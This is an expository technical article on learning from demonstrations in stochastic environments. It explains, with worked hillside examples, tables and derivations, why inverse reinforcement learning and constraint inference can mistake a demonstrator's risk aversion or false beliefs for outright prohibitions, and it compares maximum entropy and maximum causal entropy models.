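# Telling Risk Aversion from Prohibition When Learning from Demonstrations in Stochastic Environments

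## Why a demonstrator might avoid a region

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a program, the learner, works out how to do a task from a record of a person or another machine, the demonstrator, doing it. Engineers use the method mostly where they cannot write down what they want. For example, an experienced driver can merge onto a busy road without being able to say how large a gap she requires. A programmer who tried to specify the gap would probably get it wrong, but her driving contains at least some of that information.

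A record of a demonstrator's car trips shows where she drove and, by omission, which regions she avoided. The learner has to infer why she avoided them, which is easy to get wrong when outcomes depend partly on chance. A rule may forbid her from entering a region. She may have found that going there lowers her result on average. Or the average may be acceptable, even better than that of the route she chooses, but she dislikes how widely the results vary. The records can look the same in all three cases. They diverge once the road gets icier or the payoffs change, but by then the learner is already acting on one of the explanations.

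### Decisions with partly random outcomes

The usual model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (possible situations), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number earned at each step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

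A transition is stochastic if the same action in the same state can end in different places. In the grid world of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021), a traveller picks one of eight compass directions, but one time in ten she moves in one of the other seven, chosen at random. The chance of moving in an unintended direction is the slip probability, written p from here on.

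A policy is the decision maker's plan, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from one run. When slips can happen, a policy determines only the probability of each possible return, so the return has a spread as well as an average (the expected return). A demonstration records the states and actions of a single run, so it gives very little information about those probabilities. A demonstrator who got across safely may have had a one-in-five chance of slipping, or no chance at all.

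Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A model of this kind assigns a low reward to a road that people avoid.

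Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) attributes the same avoidance to a rule. The learner usually takes the reward as known and infers which constraints would make the demonstrator's choices the best ones allowed. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) state the problem this way in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, with autonomous driving and warehouse work in mind. The reasoning is roughly that if a capable demonstrator never took a higher-reward route, a constraint must have prohibited it.

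That argument depends heavily on knowing the reward, as an example from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows. The shortest path to a goal earns 10, the next shortest earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the one worth 9. A learner can conclude that the shortest path is forbidden or that it carries a hidden penalty of, say, 2. Both conclusions fit every demonstration exactly, so more of the same data cannot distinguish them, a problem called partial identifiability. If the longer path's reward drops to 7, a learner that inferred the penalty takes the shortest path, which it values at 8, while a learner that inferred the prohibition still avoids it. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem for rewards alone. A whole family of reward functions can lead to identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities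 but to different behaviour when those probabilities change.

In their common forms, IRL and ICRL leave little room for the demonstrator's attitude to variability in returns. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the expected return. If she is in fact cautious, IRL fits her caution as part of the reward, while ICRL, which holds the reward fixed, presumably fits it as a constraint that she never had.

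### Three kinds of constraint

The word "constraint" covers rules that differ a good deal in how much bad luck they allow.

A prohibition, or hard constraint, bars the demonstrator from ever entering a state or taking an action, whatever the payoff. Zhang and colleagues write it as a condition that must hold with probability 1 at every time step. This is reasonable in their model, where each action has only one possible result. When outcomes are random, the condition becomes severe for rules about states. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the forbidden state violates it, and if outcomes are random everywhere, there may be no permitted action left. Rules about actions do not have this problem, because the demonstrator controls what she attempts even when she does not control where she ends up. McPherson and colleagues therefore allow some probability of violating constraints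 on states, but none for constraints on actions.

The permitted risk is set by a chance constraint, which limits the probability of reaching a bad state. Each bad state x has its own threshold ψ(x), and no single move may have a probability higher than ψ(x) of landing on x. A threshold of 0 is a hard ban, and a threshold of 1 is no constraint. In the experiment, every threshold was 0.25. The demonstrator therefore could not head straight for a bad cell, because she would reach it nine times in ten. She could walk right beside it, because each move had only a one in seventy chance of slipping into it. Over twenty such moves, the chance of landing there at least once is about one in four, but all twenty are permitted because the constraint applies to each move separately.

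One can also cap the probability of a violation over the whole run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint and report that most work uses an approximation because solving it directly is hard. It is still close to how people state safety rules for robots. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of capping the probability of hitting an obstacle at any time during an episode.

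An expected-cost constraint attaches a cost to bad events and requires the average accumulated cost to stay below a budget. It is among the most popular formulations, according to Wachi and colleagues, in part because accumulated cost has the same mathematical structure as accumulated reward. Because the constraint applies only to the average, some runs can go far over the budget as long as others come in under it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* includes a toy problem that illustrates how far over budget a run can go.

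In that 2021 paper, a player gains one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage each time she goes left, and the game ends when she goes right. If a rule caps total damage at 5 in every run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If it caps only the average at 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the second, one run in six ends with no damage and about 13 percent end with more than 10 units.

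Chance constraints and expected-cost constraints are easily confused. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that relates them: the probability of entering a bad state at least once is never more than the expected number of entries. Someone who makes three crossings a day, each with a 0.1 chance of a fall, can expect 0.3 falls a day, but her chance of at least one fall is 0.271. A limit of 0.28 would allow her to continue if it applied to the probability, but not if it applied to the expected number. Mestres and colleagues show that, with a suitable choice of cost, a budget on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability, but the two formulations are still not equivalent.

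### The two-route example

A small example shows how the explanations overlap. A demonstrator has to cross a hillside. A detour round the back is safe and worth 6. A strip beside a ledge is quicker and worth 10 if she keeps her footing, but with probability p she slips over the ledge and the trip is worth −20. These figures are total returns, so they already include time, effort and injury. The learner knows the payoffs and p, and for now we assume the demonstrator does too.

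Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a teaching exercise familiar to most students of reinforcement learning, is similar to this example. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100. The original version involves no chance, so a walker loses nothing by keeping right at the edge. A later version adds slippery ground, so a walker at the edge might slip off.

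The expected return of the strip is

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p.

It equals the 6 of the detour when p is 2/15, or about 0.133. Suppose now that the demonstrator takes the detour every time.

At p = 0.2 the strip is worth 4 on average. A demonstrator who cares only about the expected return will avoid it, so the learner can explain the avoidance without assuming a rule or any special caution. Either remains possible, though, and a demonstrator under a strict ban would take exactly the same path.

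At p = 0.1 the strip is worth 7 on average, one more than the detour. A risk-neutral demonstrator would take the strip, so the detour now needs another explanation. One candidate is risk aversion, the willingness to accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variation or a milder worst case. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, illustrate it with a choice between $100 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. Kwon and colleagues class this as a cognitive bias, whereas Lazzati and Metelli treat risk-sensitive choice as something rational agents do. The disagreement matters to a designer deciding whether a robot should copy the caution or correct it.

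At p = 0 the strip is worth 10 for certain, so risk aversion gives the demonstrator no reason to avoid it. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that when transitions are deterministic, a demonstrator's attitude to risk does not affect which policies are best for her. If she still goes round the back at p = 0, only a prohibition on the strip explains it.

That last inference is the clearest in the example, but it holds only at p = 0. For any p above zero, some degree of risk aversion will account for the detour. At p = 0.01 the strip is worth 9.7 on average, so a demonstrator who prefers 6 gives up an average of 3.7 to avoid a 1% chance of falling. Most people would find that extreme, but it is consistent with risk aversion, and a learner that can fit any degree of risk aversion can explain the detour without a prohibition. The inference also assumes that the payoffs are known. If the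 strip had a private drawback for the demonstrator worth more than 4, such as a bad smell, she would avoid it at p = 0 even without a rule against it.

### Five explanations for one detour

With the example in place, the three basic explanations can take an exact form.

- The strip is forbidden. The demonstrator avoids it at every p and for every payoff.
- The strip is worth less on average. She is risk-neutral and avoids it when 10 − 30p is below 6, so when p is above 2/15.
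- The strip is too variable. She avoids it when her certainty equivalent for the gamble, the sure return that she values as much as the gamble, is below 6. For a risk-averse demonstrator this can happen while the average is still well above 6.

The demonstrator may also be following a rule that limits the risk of falling, not use of the strip itself. Under a chance constraint with a threshold of 0.05, for example, she may use the strip whenever p is 0.05 or less. At p = 0.1 she has to stay off it, even if she doesn't dislike risk. A hard ban on falling sets the threshold to 0, so she may use the strip only when p = 0. It therefore matters whether a learner attaches the prohibition to the strip or to the fall. "Never walk on the strip" and "never fall off the ledge" both rule out the strip when the ground is at all slippery, but only the first rules it out on dry rock.

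McPherson and colleagues call their thresholds the expert's "risk tolerance", a term easily confused with risk aversion. The threshold doesn't depend on payoffs. If the prize on the strip rises from 10 to 1,000, a moderately risk-averse walker will cross at p = 0.1, but a walker bound by the 0.05 limit still has to go round. McPherson and colleagues end by asking whether a risk-sensitive model might describe human experts better, so they evidently knew that the two were competing explanations.

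The other possibility is that the demonstrator is wrong about p. If the true slip probability is 0.1 and she believes it is 0.2, she will value the strip at 4 and take the detour, even though she is not following a rule and is not averse to risk. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies demonstrators like this, whose actions look poor in the real world but would be close to optimal if their beliefs were true. One example is drivers who skid on an icy road. In a study with 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, a model of the players' beliefs about the physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. In a simulated grid world, a standard IRL method could not learn the demonstrator's reward when it assumed her beliefs were correct, but learned it accurately when given an estimate of those beliefs.

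It is common to assume that a demonstrator's beliefs match the true probabilities, but Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Behaviour alone does not reveal both rewards and beliefs, though beliefs are easier to recover when the reward is beyond dispute. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis servers, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so where they choose to serve is evidence of what they expect to happen. The two-route learner is in a partly similar position because it knows the payoffs. If it could be sure that the demonstrator was risk-neutral and under no rule, a detour at p = 0.1 would show that she believes p is above 2/15. But it cannot be sure of that, so risk aversion or a rule could also explain the detour.

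The table gives the route that each kind of demonstrator would take as the true slip probability changes and the payoffs stay put.

| Demonstrator | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a ban on the strip | detour | detour | detour |
| Risk-neutral | detour | strip | strip |
| Risk-averse enough to prefer a sure 6 at p = 0.1 | detour | detour | strip |
| Under a chance constraint on the fall, threshold 0.05 | detour | detour | strip |
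| Risk-neutral, and convinced throughout that p = 0.2 | detour | detour | detour |

At p = 0.2 all five demonstrators behave alike, so a thousand records from that setting would distinguish them no better than one. Varying p separates some of them, but risk aversion and the chance constraint still give identical rows, as do the ban and the fixed false belief. A learner that saw the demonstrator avoid the strip at p = 0 might therefore infer a prohibition when the demonstrator just did not know that the ground had dried.

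The table also assumes that demonstrators never choose the worse route by mistake. Real demonstrators sometimes do, so a learner needs a model of how often this happens. The model must account for what the demonstrator could have known at each step, which is the role of causal entropy in the methods below. Without such a model, the learner would take a single walk along the strip as proof that there is no ban, when the walk may have been a mistake.

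The distinction between caution and prohibition matters because people usually want to use what the learner has learned in conditions that differ from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway. A small gap between cars is enough when traffic is slow and dense and the weather is good, but the gap must be larger when traffic is fast and sparse and the weather is bad. Suppose a carmaker records its drivers through a wet winter and finds that they never accept a gap under forty metres. If the drivers were only being careful on wet roads but the learner records a prohibition, the car will get stuck on the slip road in a summer traffic jam, where no gap is that large. If forty metres was instead a legal minimum and the learner attributed it to caution, the car will start accepting illegally small gaps once the carmaker fits better tyres and the chance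 of a skid falls.

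## Modelling choices when outcomes are partly chance

How strongly a detour points to a ban depends on how likely the detour would have been without one. By Bayes' rule, each detour multiplies the odds of a ban (the probability that there is one, divided by the probability that there is not) by

P(detour | ban) / P(detour | no ban).

A demonstrator under a ban always goes round the back, so the numerator is 1. The denominator has to come from a model of how a demonstrator picks her route when she is free to use the strip and sometimes chooses badly.

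Much of the field takes that model from Brian Ziebart, who developed two versions of it. The 2008 version, the trajectory model, assigns a probability to each complete run. The 2010 version, the causal model, assigns a probability to each action at the point where the demonstrator chooses it. The two make identical predictions when each action has only one possible result. On a slippery hillside, however, a single detour can count as about forty times stronger evidence of a ban under one model than under the other.

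### Probabilities for whole trajectories

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on an idea from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Each trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one run, is described by counts of its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns in a car trip. If the return is a weighted sum of these counts, with unknown weights θ, then a learner whose trips have the same average feature counts as the demonstrator's also gets the same average return, whatever the weights are.

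Matching the counts does not give a unique answer, because many mixtures of trips have the same averages and many sets of weights make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Even setting all the weights to zero does, because every trip is then equally good. To choose among the mixtures, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P log P, and it is larger when P spreads its probability more evenly. The principle is to take the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data, since choosing any other would mean favouring some trips over others without support from the data.

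The derivation is short. Write f(ζ) for the feature counts of trajectory ζ. We want the P that maximises entropy while matching the average counts and summing to 1. Attach a multiplier to each condition (θ for the feature counts, λ for the sum) and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers that enforce the match thus turn out to be the reward weights. Two trajectories with the same return are equally probable, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7. To find the weights, the learner raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own trips, lowers it in the opposite case, and repeats until the averages agree.

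A temperature α also controls how noisy the demonstrator is. The model divides every return by α before taking the exponential, so she is nearly perfect when α is small and nearly random when α is large. All figures below use α = 1 unless otherwise noted.

On dry ground the hillside has two trajectories, the strip worth 10 and the detour worth 6, so the model makes the strip e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the detour. The demonstrator can make mistakes, but she will rarely choose a trajectory worth 4 less.

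Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model in which drivers take the fastest road and 77.3 percent for one that treats each turn as a separate noisy choice. The gain over the turn-by-turn model is modest, but the setting suits the trajectory model well. A driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left, so choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory, and it makes sense to give trajectories probabilities according to how much the driver would like them.

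### Slippery ground

On the hillside the demonstrator can choose to walk on the strip, but she cannot choose to walk on the strip and keep her footing. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probability of the luck it requires:

P(ζ) ≈ T(ζ) × exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where T(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the way. They were open about this being an approximation, good when randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. For our demonstrator that condition fails badly, because the chance of a slip may be her whole reason for staying off the strip.

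At p = 0.2 there are three possible trajectories, with these weights:

- the detour: e⁶, or about 403
- the strip without a slip: 0.8 × e¹⁰, or about 17,621
- the strip with a fall: 0.2 × e⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000004

The strip's two weights total about 44 times the detour's weight. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the strip 98 percent of the time, even though the strip is worth 4 on average and the detour is worth 6.

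The logarithm of the strip's total weight shows what has gone wrong. It is

log(0.8 × e¹⁰ + 0.2 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ 9.78,

so the trajectory model treats the gamble as if it were a sure return of 9.78. In general it values a gamble at log E[exp(return)], where E means the average over outcomes, and not at E[return]. The exponential makes the good outcome so heavy that the bad one hardly registers. Changing the fall from −20 to −2,000 would leave the 9.78 where it is. The risk of falling enters only through log 0.8, a deduction of 0.22 from the best case, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as paying a "log cost" to choose a better outcome. On these terms the strip stays the favourite until p passes 0.98, where its average return is about −19.

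Gleave and Toyer also give a quick way to see that the formula describes something impossible. If a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce trajectories containing it more often than ε. The safe crossing depends on an event with probability 0.8, so no policy can achieve it more than 80% of the time, yet the formula gives it a probability of about 0.98.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) later gave the stochastic model a less heuristic derivation in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They minimise the KL-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, whereas the original maximises an entropy. Their derivation does not change what the formula predicts on the hillside.

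Lowering the temperature does not help either, even though a less noisy demonstrator ought to choose better. At a temperature of 0.5, the trajectory model favours the strip by about 2,400 to 1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the value it assigns to the gamble approaches the best-case value of 10. The model favours the detour only above a temperature of about 29, and even then by no more than 1.02 to 1.

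### The same mistake in control as inference

The formula also appears in a branch of reinforcement learning that treats planning as statistical inference, where the source of the error is easier to see. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives every step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward). (Subtracting a constant from all the rewards keeps this below 1.) It then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took. Given that assumption, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to T(ζ) × exp(R(ζ)), as in the trajectory model.

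Working backwards from the end of the run, Levine obtains a value for each action a in each state s. Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and V the value of being in a state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))].

Levine calls the resulting values optimistic. One very good outcome can make the value high even when disastrous outcomes are likely, and an agent that acts on such values will take extreme risks.

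The problem is that supposing everything went well leads us to infer that the agent was lucky, as well as something about her actions. On the hillside, a walker on the strip has a one in five chance of having slipped. Given that every step was "optimal", that chance drops to about one in 43 trillion. Someone who judged lottery tickets as an investment by asking only winners would make the same error. Levine describes this error as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics as well as her actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true probabilities.

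His remedy is to freeze the dynamics. The inferred actions may differ from random ones, but the transition probabilities have to stay as they are. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the randomness of her own choices, and the ordinary average comes back:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

### Causal entropy

Ziebart's 2010 model reaches that equation through inverse reinforcement learning. The learner still matches feature counts but maximises a different form of entropy.

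Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into two sums. Leaving out discounting, and writing S and A for the state and action at each time t,

H(trajectory) = Σ H(S_t | S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}) + Σ H(A_t | S_t).

The sum over states is the transition entropy, the randomness that the environment contributes. The sum over actions is the causal entropy, the randomness in the demonstrator's choices given what she knew when she made them. Only the causal entropy measures how noisy she is. Maximising both entropies together rewards her for picking actions with unpredictable results, a side effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) calls "bonus entropy".

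For the strip at p = 0.2, the bonus is 0.5, the entropy of an 80–20 chance in natural-log units. With the dynamics held fixed, it would raise the strip's value from 4 to 4.5. This is a bias towards risk, but it is small compared with the jump from 4 to 9.78, most of which comes from letting the outcome probabilities adapt to the reward.

The word "causal" refers to the order in which things become known. Causal entropy conditions each action only on the present and the past, whereas ordinary conditional entropy of actions given states conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Conditioning on later states treats the demonstrator as if she knew in advance whether she would keep her footing, and if she knew that she would, she would take the strip.

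The derivation runs in parallel with the earlier one. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest causal entropy whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's. Attaching multipliers θ to the matching condition turns the problem into one expression, the Lagrangian:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[f] − E_D[f]),

where H(π) is the causal entropy, E_π[f] is the average feature count under the policy and E_D[f] is the average in the demonstrations. For fixed θ the demonstrations' term is a constant. What remains to maximise is the expected return, with θ as the reward weights, plus the causal entropy.

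This can be solved backwards. At the last step, the best policy maximises Σ π(a) × (r(a) − log π(a)) over the available actions. The solution makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)), and the maximum it reaches is log Σ exp(r(a)). One step earlier the problem has the same shape, except that each action also brings the average value of whatever state comes next. Repeating this back to the start gives three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations:

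Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking an action, V is the value of being in a state, and π is the probability of each action. The equations are called "soft" because they set V to the log of a sum of exponentials, a smoothed version of the maximum, where ordinary planning would use the largest Q. After solving them, the learner adjusts θ to shrink the gap in feature counts, and repeats both steps until the gap closes.

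The smoothing also raises a state's value when the state offers more good options. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A model that scores each turn only by the best route beyond it splits the drivers evenly at the first fork, so half take the separate route and a quarter take each of the other two. With soft values, the shared stretch scores log 2 higher than the separate route, so a third of the drivers take each route.

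The causal and trajectory models differ only in how they treat chance outcomes. Both take a soft maximum over actions, which is reasonable because the demonstrator chooses her actions. The trajectory model also takes a soft maximum over chance outcomes, log E[exp(V(s′))], although she does not choose them. The causal model uses the expected value, E[V(s′)]. These quantities are equal when each action has a single possible result, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model then reduces to P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z, the formula for deterministic environments.

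In the hillside example with p = 0.2, the causal model assigns the strip its average return of 4 and the detour a return of 6. The odds of taking the detour are then e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the demonstrator takes it 88 percent of the time.

Economists had already derived the same policy from different assumptions. Osa and colleagues trace it to work that John Rust published in 1994, in which people choose perfectly but respond to random "shocks" that the economist cannot observe. In Rust's version, a walk along the strip at p = 0.2 need not be a mistake, because she may have had an unrecorded reason for it that day, such as wanting to see the view.

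### What one detour is worth as evidence

At p = 0.2, the causal model gives a free demonstrator a 0.88 chance of taking the detour, so observing one detour multiplies the odds of a ban by 1/0.88, or about 1.14. The increase should be small, because a sensible walker would take the detour even without a ban. The trajectory model gives the detour a chance of only 0.022, so the same observation multiplies the odds by about 45.

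Suppose a learner initially gives a ban a 1 percent probability. Under the trajectory model, this rises to 31 percent after one detour and 95 percent after two. Under the causal model, it is only 1.3 percent after two detours, and reaching 31 percent would take about thirty. A learner using the trajectory model, which is the wrong one here, therefore mistakes ordinary good sense for evidence of a ban.

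The gap depends on how slippery the ground is.

| Slip probability | Value of strip, causal model | One detour multiplies odds of ban by | Value of strip, trajectory model | One detour multiplies odds of ban by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 56 | 10 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3.7 | 9.89 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.14 | 9.78 | 45 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 1.00 | 9.31 | 28 |

Under the causal model, a detour is strong evidence of a prohibition when the ground is dry (p = 0) but almost no evidence when it is treacherous (p = 0.2). Under the trajectory model, the evidence is nearly as strong in both cases. Observing the demonstrator in different conditions is the most obvious way to tell caution from a rule, but a learner using the trajectory model would gain little from it.

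A learner that fits a reward instead of testing for a ban runs into a related problem. Suppose it sees the detour 88 percent of the time and fits the trajectory model to this behaviour. Penalising the fall more heavily cannot explain the detours, because no penalty on the fall brings the strip's value below 9.78. The learner has to penalise the strip itself, and a penalty of about 5.8 reproduces the 88 percent. It would then value the strip at 4.2 on dry ground and keep taking the detour, whereas the demonstrator, who only disliked falling, would cross.

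The causal model needs an accurate slip probability. If the learner assumes the ground is dry when p is really 0.2, one detour multiplies the odds of a ban by 56, which is worse than the trajectory model with the right p. This is a practical problem because a demonstrator who always goes round the back provides no data on how slippery the strip is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out that demonstrations mostly show desired behaviour in desired states, and that a wrong transition model can falsify the inferred reward. They estimate the reward, the true dynamics and the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics together, because her choices carry information about all three. In a synthetic task and a transfer task, this gave more accurate estimates from less data. On the hillside, however,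 the detour is evidence about p only to the extent that the learner can rule out a ban.

### The RiskyPath test

The hillside figures were calculated by hand, but researchers have also run the algorithms on a similar task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small environments, each designed to test for a single fault, like a unit test in programming. One of them, RiskyPath, simplifies an example from Ziebart's doctoral thesis.

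RiskyPath has four states. From the start, a safe action leads to a middle state and from there to the goal. A risky action leads straight to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half. The goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the trap −100, and the agent can't leave either. A run lasts only five steps, so reaching the goal one step sooner adds 1 to the total reward, which is the most the risky action can gain. The safe path is clearly better on average. In the trajectory model, though, the penalty for the 50% chance is only log 2, or about 0.69. This is less than the possible gain of 1, so the risky action scores higher.

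Freire and colleagues tested algorithms that learn from demonstrations, using demonstrations from an optimal policy. They also tested one that learns from comparisons between trajectories and, as a baseline, one that receives the true reward. They trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds and computed the exact expected return of the policy it learned. Maximum entropy IRL did poorly and maximum causal entropy IRL did well, as the theory predicts. Their version of maximum entropy IRL learned rewards only for states, so it could not penalize the risky action itself. That probably left it worse off than the hillside learner.

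The other algorithms in the comparison avoided the fault. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms judging each state-action pair separately instead of whole trajectories. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines as learning a direct mapping from states to actions without modelling the reward. A cloned walker goes round the back because the demonstrator did. It draws no false conclusion about the demonstrator's reasons, but it also has no basis for changing its route when the ground dries.

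Adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training one network to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, also passed. This result is a little better than its theory guarantees. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the key results behind it hold only in deterministic environments, and that guided cost learning, another method for large problems, relies directly on the trajectory model. An engineer who needs a method that scales may therefore assume deterministic outcomes without meaning to.

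RiskyPath is a four-state task designed to trigger this one failure. The results confirm that the failure happens in working code, but give little evidence of how serious it is in realistic tasks. The taxi data suggest that it can be negligible where outcomes depend little on chance. It should matter most where a demonstrator avoids something because of what might happen there, which is also where a learner is most likely to infer a rule against it.

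### Caution under the causal model

Causal entropy corrects the treatment of luck, but the demonstrator is still assumed to be risk-neutral about returns, as in ordinary IRL. In the soft Bellman equations, the future enters only through the average E[V(s′)], and the entropy term measures only the randomness of her choices, not of their results. If we replaced the strip at p = 0.2 with a path always worth 4, the causal model's odds would still be 7.4 to 1 for the detour, though a risk-averse walker would find the certain 4 far more attractive than the gamble.

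At p = 0.1 this leads the learner to mistake caution for a ban. The strip is worth 7 on average, so under the causal model the odds that a demonstrator under no ban takes it are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and each detour multiplies the odds of a ban by 3.7. A demonstrator who is under no ban but is cautious enough to prefer a sure 6 goes round the back every time, and after ten trips the odds of a ban have grown by a factor of about 500,000. The constraint inference of McPherson and colleagues, which builds on the causal model, is open to the same error. To avoid it, a learner needs a model in which the demonstrator's attitude to risk can also vary.

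## Inferring a prohibition from safe demonstrations

So far the learner has considered only one possible ban. On a real map any cell, road or manoeuvre might be off limits, alone or in combination, and thirty cells allow more than a billion sets of forbidden cells. The learner cannot test every set, so it needs a way to search them. It must also infer the bans without seeing a rule broken, because all the demonstrators in the record complied.

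### A greedy search

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised the search that most later methods extend. It applies to tasks where every action has one certain result. The learner starts from a nominal model, which has the right dynamics and reward but no constraints, and works in rounds:

1. It lists the states and actions that might be forbidden.
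2. It crosses off every candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. It works out how much more probable the demonstrations would be under each remaining ban.
4. It adopts the ban that helps most, and returns to step 3 with that ban in place.

A ban makes the demonstrations more probable because it removes alternatives. Under the trajectory model, a permitted trajectory ζ has probability

P(ζ | C) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z_C,

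where C is the set of bans and Z_C adds up exp(R) over the permitted trajectories only. A new ban shrinks Z_C and leaves exp(R(ζ)) alone, so every demonstration becomes more probable by the same factor. The best ban is the one that takes the most probability away from trips that nobody made.

On the dry hillside, banning the strip makes each detour 56 times as probable. Suppose there is also a muddy path worth 2, which nobody uses either. Banning the mud first would make a detour only 0.03 percent more probable, because hardly anyone would choose the mud even if it were allowed. The learner therefore picks the strip as the first prohibition.

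Choosing bans one at a time can miss the best combination. But because this is a maximum coverage problem, such a greedy search always removes at least 63 percent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

Deciding when to stop adding bans is harder, because a ban that no demonstration violates can never make the demonstrations less probable. A learner that kept going would forbid every place no demonstrator had visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, stop when the best remaining ban raises the log-likelihood by less than a set amount. They tested this on a small grid without slips, using 20 runs by two kinds of simulated walker, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. The learner correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary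 tiles that neither kind of walker had visited.

### From bans to thresholds

Scobee and Sastry's formula comes from the trajectory model, so on slippery ground it scores the strip by its best outcome. McPherson and colleagues replaced the trajectory model with the causal model and allowed a constraint to be either an outright ban or a threshold on risk.

In their version, a candidate is either a forbidden action or a bad state x with a threshold ψ(x), the highest chance of landing on x allowed for any single move.

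The learner then solves the soft Bellman equations of the previous section with one change. The sum that gives the value of a state runs over the permitted actions only:

V(x) = log Σ exp(Q(x, a)), for permitted a.

An action that breaks a constraint gets probability 0, and the probability it would otherwise have had is divided among the remaining actions. The demonstrator can still choose badly, but only among the allowed actions.

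To compare candidates, the learner computes a ratio for each:

F = exp(V_new) / exp(V_old),

where V_old is the value of the starting state under the constraints adopted so far and V_new is its value once the candidate joins them. Each demonstration becomes 1/F times as probable under the new constraint. (When outcomes are random, this holds on average over the luck, not exactly for every run.) The learner adopts the candidate with the smallest F.

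At p = 0.1 the strip is worth 7 and the detour 6, so exp(V_old) is e⁷ + e⁶, or about 1,500. Banning the strip leaves only e⁶, or about 403. F is therefore 0.27, and each detour becomes 3.7 times as probable, which matches the earlier figure. When there is only a single choice, F is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would have complied with the ban anyway.

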